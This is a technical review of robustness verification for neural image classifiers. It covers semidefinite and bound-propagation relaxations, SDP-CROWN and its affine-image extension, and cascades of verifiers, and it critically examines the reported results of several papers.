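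This resembles branch and bound. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio combine the two approaches in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*. They add linear constraints based on eigenvectors and prove that branching can reduce the remaining error to zero. But every subproblem is then a semidefinite program, which takes much longer to solve than a round of bound propagation.

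### Solving the doubly non-negative relaxation

General-purpose solvers for semidefinite programs take time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of neurons. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) replaced them with a solver that needs less memory and proved that the new formulation has the same optimum as the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues. The doubly non-negative relaxation is even harder to solve because it adds a constraint for every entry of the matrix.

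*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) writes P as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. For n rows, this leaves 2n unknowns instead of about n²/2, and P is automatically positive semidefinite. But the problem is no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum. The value there might not be a valid bound on the network, and a verifier that relied on it could certify an input that is not robust.

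The method therefore needs a separate proof that the optimum is global. This requires a set of multipliers, or penalty weights, that makes a certain matrix positive semidefinite. For the older relaxation, the multipliers are typically unique, so one calculation shows whether the optimum is global. The non-negativity constraints allow many sets of multipliers, and the set the solver returns may fail even if another would work. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues search for the set that makes the matrix's smallest eigenvalue as large as possible. If that eigenvalue is at least 0, the optimum is global.

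On 100 random networks of the size that Brown and colleagues used, the method matched the exact answer in 95% of the queries. Tests on wider and deeper random networks gave similar results. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances, and the two-column solver found its optimum in 84% to 100% of the queries, depending on the network's shape. The check never accepted a local optimum that was not global.

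The conventional solver ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 inputs, 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons and 11 outputs, or 143 values in total. The two-column solver continued, and its running time grew roughly linearly in the tests. The tests measured only speed, because the perturbation set was a single point. Finding the multipliers still requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the complete method does not yet scale. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained networks.

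### One extra number per layer

*SDP-CROWN* takes the opposite approach and adds a small part of the semidefinite relaxation to bound propagation. It is designed for ℓ2 perturbations, which are limited in the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel. The perturbation set is then a ball of radius ρ, but ordinary bound propagation builds its linear bounds for the much larger box around this ball.

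SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of those linear bounds but recalculates the constant term for the ball. This adds one parameter per layer, which gradient steps can optimise along with the others. A full semidefinite relaxation needs about n² parameters for a layer of n neurons.

Consider the sum of 100 ReLU outputs whose inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 around 0. For the smallest box containing the ball, the best upper bound of the usual form is half the sum of the inputs plus 50. For the ball itself, the constant 50 can be reduced to 5. The sum of the inputs is at most 10 on the ball, so this change lowers the bound from 55 to 10, which is the exact maximum.

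The table below gives verified accuracy on 200 images for some of the paper's networks, with the average time per image in brackets. The neuron counts include inputs and outputs. The "Lipschitz" column uses a much simpler bound, the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input.

| Network | Neurons | α-CROWN | BICCOS | Lipschitz | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit from PGD |
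|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 38% (198 s) | 29% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 54% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 5,598 | 0% (17 s) | 17% (265 s) | 77.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 84.5% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,858 | 0% (66 s) | 0% (304 s) | 77% | 79.5% (88 s) | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 0% (8.7 s) | 3% (302 s) | 33% | 49.5% (16 s) | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 65,546 | 2.5% (47 s) | 6% (282 s) | 47.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 72.5% |

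A full semidefinite verifier finished only on the smallest network, where it took 0.3 hours per image and verified 53%. SDP-CROWN was much faster there but far less tight, verifying 32.5%. This one direct comparison does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that SDP-CROWN's tightness approaches that of computationally intensive semidefinite methods. The 53% figure is uncertain, however, because the follow-up paper lists an upper limit of 50.5% for this network at the same radius, and a sound verifier could not exceed that limit on the same images.

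The networks also suit the method. The researchers retrained all of them so that small input changes could cause only small score changes, which is why even the Lipschitz bound beats BICCOS on most of them. The networks' standard accuracy is low, between 79% and 89.5% on MNIST.

### Geometric and functional loss

Chiu and colleagues later extended SDP-CROWN to networks without this special training. They traced its remaining slack to geometric loss, which comes from enlarging the set of possible ReLU inputs, and functional loss, which comes from the choice of linear bounds over the enlarged set.

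The geometric loss arises because a layer's weights can turn a ball into a thin, tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN then encloses in an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. Suppose x lies in the unit disc, and a layer computes z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂. The difference z₁ − z₂ equals 0.2x₂, so it never exceeds 0.2. The enclosing shape is a circle of radius √2, on which the difference can reach 2. The individual ranges of z₁ and z₂ do not rule out this value either. The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the equations that link z₁ and z₂ to x, so it keeps the true limit of 0.2.

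The functional loss arises because SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from bounds designed for a box. Even if the true set is smaller, a line with the wrong slope may already touch it, leaving no room to shift the line closer. The new method optimises the slopes together with the constant terms.

Keeping the link to x exact would require a large matrix to be positive semidefinite at every step. Chiu and colleagues replace this requirement with a condition that is easier to check. After a rescaling that the method also optimises, each diagonal entry must be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Every symmetric matrix that passes is positive semidefinite, so the bounds remain valid, but some positive semidefinite matrices fail, which makes the bounds somewhat looser. The condition works well for convolutional layers, where each neuron depends on a small patch of the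 image and most entries of the matrix are zero.

On the five networks without special training, the results were as follows, again with the average time per image:

| Network | ρ | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching | Upper limit from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 30.5% (112 s) | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 3.5% (147 s) | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) | 98.5% |
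| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 25% (104 s) | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 13.5% (123 s) | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 13.5% (116 s) | 14.5% (7 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) | 53% |

Without branching, the new method verified 17 to 57.5 points more robust accuracy than the best earlier method on each network. With branching, it verified 27 to 63.5 points more. The earlier methods had underestimated robust accuracy on the second network by at least 63.5 points. The remaining uncertainty is only 2 points on that network, but still 11 to 14.5 points on the CIFAR-10 networks.

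The largest of these five networks has 9,326 neurons, and Chiu and colleagues applied the affine-image constraint only to the first layer. They also ran the new verifier on the CIFAR-10 network with 65,546 neurons, where verified accuracy rose from 63.5% to 66.5% without branching. That gain did not come from the affine-image constraint, because they used the old enclosing ball on the specially trained networks, including this one. All the experiments use ℓ2 perturbations. The bounds also have a version for changes limited pixel by pixel, but the paper reports no verified accuracy for that case, where ordinary bound propagation already works much better.

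## Running verifiers in stages, from cheap to expensive

A semidefinite verifier can take hours on an image that a faster verifier would have certified in seconds. If the faster verifier runs first, the slower one needs to run only on the images left uncertified.

Tjeng and colleagues used this idea inside their mixed-integer verifier. The verifier first bounds each neuron with interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs only for neurons that still look unstable, because tighter bounds would not change the encoding of a stable neuron. On one MNIST network, this cut the average time per image from 7.77 to 3.52 seconds without enlarging the search that followed.

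In *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, Mangal and Pasareanu (2022) proposed running separate checkers in stages on networks in use. Over-approximate checkers can prove robustness, under-approximate checkers can find counterexamples, and an exact checker handles the cases they leave unresolved. In February 2026, Maleki and Adibi applied staging to incomplete verifiers and called the method Cascading Robustness Verification.

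### How the cascade works

The cascade orders the verifiers by cost and uses the same order for every image:

1. Run the cheapest verifier.
2. If it certifies the image, go on to the next image.
3. If it does not, run the next verifier on the same image.
4. If the last verifier also fails, leave the image uncertified.

Linear relaxations run first and semidefinite ones later. If it is unclear which of two verifiers is faster, Maleki and Adibi suggest timing both on a small sample. If they take about as long as each other, the tighter one should run first.

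An image needs only one certificate, because all the verifiers bound the worst-case margin of the same network. But every stage must be sound. Sound verifiers never certify a non-robust image, so every such image reaches the unsound verifier if the cascade contains one. For example, a cascade that included NNV as it ran in the 2025 competition would have counted NNV's wrong answers as certified images.

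Cascading several networks is riskier than cascading verifiers. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* shows that the usual certificate for a cascade of networks is unsound. The cascade returns the prediction of the first network that can certify its own prediction. A small change to the input can make that certification fail, and the cascade then uses another network, which may predict a different class.

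### Overlapping and nested certificates

Write X for the set of test images and Sᵢ for the images that verifier i certifies. Maleki and Adibi's first theorem gives the cascade's verified accuracy:

verified accuracy = |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₜ| / |X|

A cascade's certified accuracy is at least that of the best single verifier and at most the sum of all the verifiers' accuracies. Suppose that, out of ten images, an LP verifier certifies images 1 to 4 and a semidefinite verifier certifies images 3 to 8. The cascade certifies images 1 to 8, or 80%, while the two verifiers certify 40% and 60% on their own.

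Maleki and Adibi also use stages within one verifier, in a procedure they call Stepwise Relaxation. It divides the verifier's constraints into blocks, solves the problem with only some of them, and restores another block whenever the bound is not yet good enough. Each version contains all the constraints of the one before. A smaller feasible set never gives a worse bound, so each version certifies everything that the previous one did:

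S₁ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ … ⊆ Sₖ

The union of these sets is Sₖ. The second theorem therefore gives a verified accuracy of |Sₖ|/|X|, the same as running the full constraint set on every image. Stepwise Relaxation can save time but cannot certify any additional images.

A cascade can certify more inputs than its best stage only if no single stage certifies every input that the others do. This is possible with LP and semidefinite verifiers, since neither feasible set contains the other. Even then, the cascade cannot certify more than a single relaxation that imposes the constraints of all its stages at once, such as the combination by Batten and colleagues. The cascade's advantage is that it avoids solving this larger problem.

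The cascade also discards partial results because it passes whole images to the next verifier. It can therefore fail to certify an image when two verifiers together rule out every incorrect class but neither does so alone. Passing on only the unresolved classes would avoid this and save time.

### When an early stage pays

Let Tᵢ be the average time that verifier i takes per image. According to the first theorem, the cascade's total time is

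|X| · T₁ + |X \ S₁| · T₂ + … + |X \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₜ₋₁)| · Tₜ

where X \ S₁ means the images that the first verifier did not certify. In the example with ten images, suppose the LP takes 1 minute and the semidefinite program takes 30. Six images reach the second stage, so the total is 10 + 6 × 30 = 190 minutes, compared with 300 for the semidefinite verifier alone.

The formula also shows when an early stage is worth running. If it certifies a share p of the images, the average time per image for two stages is T₁ + (1 − p)T₂. Without the first stage, the average is T₂. The first stage therefore saves time only if T₁ is less than pT₂, or

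p > T₁ / T₂

Running a faster verifier first saves time only if the fraction of inputs it certifies exceeds its running time divided by the next stage's. In the tests by Raghunathan and colleagues, the LP took about 5 minutes and the semidefinite program about 25, so the LP had to certify more than 20% of the images to save time. It certified 78% on the network trained on an LP-based bound, which would have reduced the average time per image from 25 minutes to 10.5. On the other two networks it certified 3% and 0%, so running it first would have raised the average to about 29 and 30 minutes.

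A very fast first stage almost always pays. If bound propagation takes one second and the next verifier takes five minutes, it needs to certify only one image in 300. Intermediate stages of similar cost are harder to justify, as Maleki and Adibi's own illustration shows. It has three nested versions of a verifier, each taking twice as long as the one before. The first version certifies 40% of the images and the second certifies another 40%. If the full version takes one unit of time, the average is

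0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.75

This saves 25% of the compute. But the first version certifies 40% of the images and uses 50% as much compute as the second. Without it, the second version would certify 80% of the images, and the average compute would drop to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

In a longer cascade, the relevant success rate for a stage is the share of images reaching it that it certifies. An early stage can still save time at a slightly lower rate if it certifies images that the next stage could not, because those images would otherwise go on to even slower verifiers.

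The best order depends on both how long each verifier takes and what fraction of images it certifies. Running verifier A before verifier B takes T_A + (1 − p_A)T_B on average, and the reverse order takes T_B + (1 − p_B)T_A. A should therefore go first if p_A/T_A is larger than p_B/T_B, that is, if it certifies more images per minute.

An image that no stage can certify takes more computation with a cascade than without one, because every verifier runs on it. An attack program could remove many of these images early. Maleki and Adibi ran PGD attacks only to evaluate their results. On one network at ε = 0.25, the attack succeeded on 58% of the images and their LP verifier certified 14%. Using both as early stages would have left 28% for the semidefinite verifier instead of 86%.

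### Restoring semidefinite constraints in steps

Maleki and Adibi tested their methods on the two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons that Raghunathan and colleagues had tested: Grad-NN, trained using a bound on its gradient, and LP-NN, trained using an LP-based bound. They also used Raghunathan and colleagues' semidefinite verifier, which took about 35 minutes per wrong class on a six-core processor.

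They compared three versions of this verifier. According to the paper's appendix, the loosest version omits the two linear ReLU conditions, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. The intermediate version includes y ≥ 0, and the full version includes both.

On the image of an 8 from earlier, restoring both conditions lowered the bound for class 2 from 0.0355 to −0.1793 in 42 minutes. The intermediate version reached −0.179 in 16 minutes. Only class 2 needed a tighter bound, but the procedure repeats the calculation for all nine wrong classes, which took the full version 338 minutes on this image.

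Fast Stepwise Relaxation, the quicker variant, leaves out constraints that seem to have little effect. It uses two rules:

- During preparation, it removes redundant constraints. A constraint is redundant if every point that satisfies the others also satisfies it. (The paper's wording has this the wrong way round.)
- It estimates on a small sample how much each new block would improve the bound, and skips the block if the gain is below a threshold such as 5%.

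Leaving out constraints keeps the verifier sound, but the second rule can make it miss certificates, because a tiny improvement is enough when L is just above zero. On another image of an 8, at ε = 0.2, the bound for class 3 was −0.00023 in the intermediate version and −0.00028 in the full version. If both bounds had been 0.00025 higher, only the full version would have ruled out class 3.

For Grad-NN, the results were as follows, with the average time per image in minutes:

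| ε | Loosest version | Intermediate version | Full version | Stepwise | Fast stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% (104) | 88% (152) | 88% (329) | 88% (231) | 88% (192) |
| 0.15 | 0% (26) | 84% (144) | 84% (318) | 84% (221) | 84% (170) |
| 0.2 | 0% (18) | 66% (121) | 66% (296) | 66% (240) | 66% (140) |
| 0.25 | 0% (18) | 22% (66) | 22% (156) | 22% (206) | 22% (84) |

At ε = 0.25, Stepwise Relaxation took 205.75 minutes, while the full version alone took 155.89. This is a slowdown of 31.98%, but the paper lists it as a speedup. Its claim of a speedup of "up to" 32% seems to come from this row. The largest real saving was 30.69%, at ε = 0.15.

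The break-even rule explains the slowdown. The intermediate version took 42% as long as the full one but certified only 22% of the images, and the loosest version certified none. Even at ε = 0.1, the loosest version did not save time, because it certified 42% of the images but took 68% as long as the intermediate version. At every radius, running only the intermediate version would have been faster than either stepwise method, with the same verified accuracy. The fast variant removed the last stage but kept the first, because its threshold is based on how much a new block improves the bound, not on whether an early stage saves time.

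All the times in the two stepwise columns match, up to rounding, what the cost formula gives for the separate versions. For example, the fast variant's time at ε = 0.1 is 103.56 + 0.58 × 152.41 = 191.96 minutes. The times therefore appear to have been calculated rather than measured in a staged run. The calculation assumes that the images left over after one stage take as long per image, on average, as the full set.

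The two weakened versions also cannot have used the constraints the paper describes. Without y ≥ z, a relaxation allows every ReLU to output 0 at once, since y = 0 satisfies both y ≥ 0 and y(y − z) = 0. Each class's score is then just its output bias, which does not depend on the image. L is therefore at least the wrong class's bias minus the right class's bias, so L can be below zero for every wrong class only if the right class has the largest bias. On any one network, such a relaxation could certify images of only one digit, about a tenth of MNIST, but Maleki and Adibi report 42% for the loosest version and 88% for the intermediate one.

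According to the paper's main text, both weakened versions also lack the quadratic condition y(y − z) = 0. That cannot be right either, because a ReLU's output would then have no upper limit and the bounds would be infinite. The second theorem does not depend on which constraints the versions contain, but the experiments do not establish which constraints a verifier can leave out without losing certificates.

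### Results for the full cascade

The cascade itself used Wong and Kolter's fast LP-based bound as its first stage and the full semidefinite verifier as its second. For Grad-NN, Maleki and Adibi report:

| ε | LP | Semidefinite | Cascade | Upper limit from PGD | Semidefinite time | Cascade time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 90% | 329 min | 191 min |
| 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 318 min | 274 min |
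| 0.2 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 72% | 296 min | 254 min |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 42% | 156 min | 134 min |

The semidefinite verifier's average time falls at larger radii because it stops as soon as it fails to certify one wrong class. The cascade's times again follow from the formula, with the LP's time counted as zero because it is far shorter than the semidefinite verifier's. At ε = 0.1, the LP certifies 42% of the images, so the cascade takes 58% of the semidefinite verifier's time.

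The calculation is less reliable when the second stage is itself stepwise. For this combination at ε = 0.1, the paper reports an average of 134 minutes, which is 58% of the stepwise average. This figure assumes that the loosest semidefinite version certifies the same share of the images the LP failed to certify as it does of all images. The LP and the loosest semidefinite version each certify 42% of the images. If these are the same images, the loosest version certifies no additional images in the cascade, and the average is about 188 minutes, almost the same as without the extra steps. If they are entirely different images, the average is about 124 minutes.

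The results at ε = 0.25 are the strongest evidence that combining verifiers certifies more images. The LP's 14% and the semidefinite verifier's 22% add up to the cascade's 36%, so no image had both certificates. The cascade also reduced the range for true robust accuracy from 22–42% to 36–42%. (The paper's introduction gives the upper limit as 48%.)

The paper doesn't state how many images it used, but all its accuracies are multiples of 2%, which fits a sample of 50. The full semidefinite verifier would have needed about 11 days for 50 images at ε = 0.1, which may explain why the sample is so small. With 50 images, the cascade's gain would be seven images at ε = 0.25 and one at ε = 0.2. If 18 of the 50 images are certified, the network's overall verified accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 50%.

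The gain may also come from solver failures rather than the strengths of the two relaxations. Maleki and Adibi write that the semidefinite solver often fails to converge on some inputs. If the sample was 50 images, the LP certified seven at both ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. These must be the same seven, because any image that the LP certifies at ε = 0.25 is also certifiable at ε = 0.2. The semidefinite verifier certified six of them at ε = 0.2 but none at ε = 0.25, where it still certified 11 others. Solver failures could explain this pattern. In that case the LP served as a backup, which is useful in practice, but a more reliable semidefinite solver might have certified the same images by itself. Maleki and Adibi do not report how many runs failed to converge.

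The LP figure at ε = 0.1 is also hard to reconcile with earlier work. Raghunathan and colleagues certified only 3% of 1,000 images on Grad-NN with the triangle relaxation, which is at least as tight as the fast bound in the cascade. The difference between 3% and 42% is too large to be due to chance. It might come from a different choice of images, or from requiring perturbed pixels to stay between black and white, which shrinks the perturbation set.

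For LP-NN, the cascade certified 88%, 84%, 82% and 78% of the images at the four radii, and PGD gave upper limits of 88%, 88%, 84% and 78%. At ε = 0.2, the LP alone certified 78% and the semidefinite verifier 66%. The paper's headline reduction of about 90% in running time also comes from this network. Most of this reduction is due to the LP, which certified about four fifths of the images in almost no time.

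However, the semidefinite verifier has the same accuracies and average times, to a hundredth of a minute, for LP-NN as for Grad-NN at all four radii. Matching accuracies at one radius would be plausible, since Raghunathan and colleagues also certified 80% on both networks at ε = 0.1. But two networks with different weights are very unlikely to have the same average times at four radii. One set of measurements was probably reported for both networks, so the comparison between LP and semidefinite results on LP-NN is unreliable.

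Maleki and Adibi call the cascade "model-agnostic" because combining verifiers makes the result depend less on how a network was trained. Combining them has this benefit only if at least one stage suits the network. Both test networks came from certified training and have one hidden layer. On a four-layer network trained on PGD attacks, Raghunathan and colleagues certified no images with the LP, so a cascade with the same two verifiers would have only one useful stage there.

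The experiments also leave out CIFAR-10. Maleki and Adibi explain that meaningful perturbations are smaller there (about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for MNIST), which leaves a narrow range in which verifiers could differ. But verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has differed by tens of points between verifiers at a single radius, so the dataset could have been a useful test.

### Adding a complete verifier

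The cascade could end with a complete verifier, but Maleki and Adibi did not test one. They wanted to study the mismatch between training and verification, and they note that most leading verifiers are not used in training. They argue that including such a verifier would mainly confirm the theorem that a cascade does at least as well as its best stage.

This leaves open whether a semidefinite stage that takes hours is worth having. Tjeng and colleagues had already tested their mixed-integer verifier on Grad-NN at ε = 0.1, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. It certified 69.19% of the test images, found adversarial examples for 14.36%, and ran out of time on the rest. It averaged 312 seconds per image, compared with 191 minutes for the cascade. The semidefinite verifier was much slower but certified a larger share of images, 80% in the larger test by Raghunathan and colleagues. Complete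 verifiers that run branch and bound on graphics processors are now far faster, and a comparison with one of them would show whether the semidefinite stage still adds anything.

The same experiment shows that even a complete verifier can benefit from another stage. An older verifier based on the network's gradient certified 65.23% of the 10,000 test images, fewer than the mixed-integer verifier, but these included 372 images on which the mixed-integer verifier had run out of time. Together, the two certified 72.91%.

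### How often verifiers complement each other

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Leiden University, gives broader evidence. König ran eight complete verifiers on 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 images per network and a one-hour limit per query. The main analysis used ε = 0.012.

König used two quantities to measure how much each verifier adds to the others. A verifier's marginal contribution is the number of queries that only it solved. Its Shapley value is the number of new queries it adds when the verifiers join a group one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If two verifiers solve the same 100 queries, each has a marginal contribution of 0 and a Shapley value of 50.

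The table shows the five verifiers that ran on ordinary processors. Each dataset had 2,500 queries about ReLU networks.

| Verifier | MNIST: solved | Solved by no other | Shapley value | CIFAR-10: solved | Solved by no other | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
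| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| All five together | 1,913 | | | 972 | | |

On MNIST, each of the five verifiers solved some queries that the other four did not. Even BaBSB, the weakest overall, solved 23 such queries. Running all five takes up to five times as much computation, so König also tested pairs with each verifier limited to half an hour. VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 MNIST queries, 18 more than VeriNet alone in a full hour. Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 CIFAR-10 queries, 48 more than Neurify alone.

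These counts include queries that a verifier solved by finding a counterexample, and solving those does not reduce false negatives. Among the robust MNIST queries, nnenum proved 1,686 and all five verifiers together proved 1,744, so the other four removed 58 of nnenum's false negatives. On CIFAR-10, 946 of the 972 solved queries were not robust. The other 26 were robust, and nnenum proved all of them, although it solved the fewest queries overall.

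König's results also do not compare relaxations directly. With enough time and memory, every complete verifier would settle every query, so the differences come from where each one ran out of resources or could not process the network. Neurify, for example, failed on many MNIST networks because it did not support their input format, and most failures on CIFAR-10 were software errors. With the tools as they are, a second verifier helps in these cases too, but better software could remove that benefit.

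Among the three verifiers that used GPUs, α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST queries (2,247), while BaDNB solved the most CIFAR-10 queries (2,332, compared with 1,828 for α,β-CROWN). BaDNB proved robustness for 86 CIFAR-10 queries and α,β-CROWN for 61, and each proved some that the other did not.

Which verifier to run first may also depend on whether the aim is to save time or money. König compared the tools at equal rental prices, which gave tools running on graphics processors about one forty-seventh of the time. They were still the most cost-efficient in many categories. But across nine radii on the MNIST ReLU networks, Marabou solved the most queries that no other tool could solve. Its contribution rose steeply with the radius ε, so the best combination of verifiers may depend on the size of the perturbation.

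König's analysis of the 2022 verification competition found much less benefit from combining tools. Among the tools that ran on graphics processors, α,β-CROWN was clearly ahead. VeriNet was the only other tool in this group to solve queries that α,β-CROWN did not, and these were a small share of the queries on convolutional and residual networks. Developers had tuned their tools to the competition's benchmarks, which included only 17 image classifiers, whereas König used default settings on 79. Even in the competition, Marabou solved 36 queries about convolutional and residual networks that no other tool solved, although it solved only 122 in that category, compared with 312 for α,β-CROWN.
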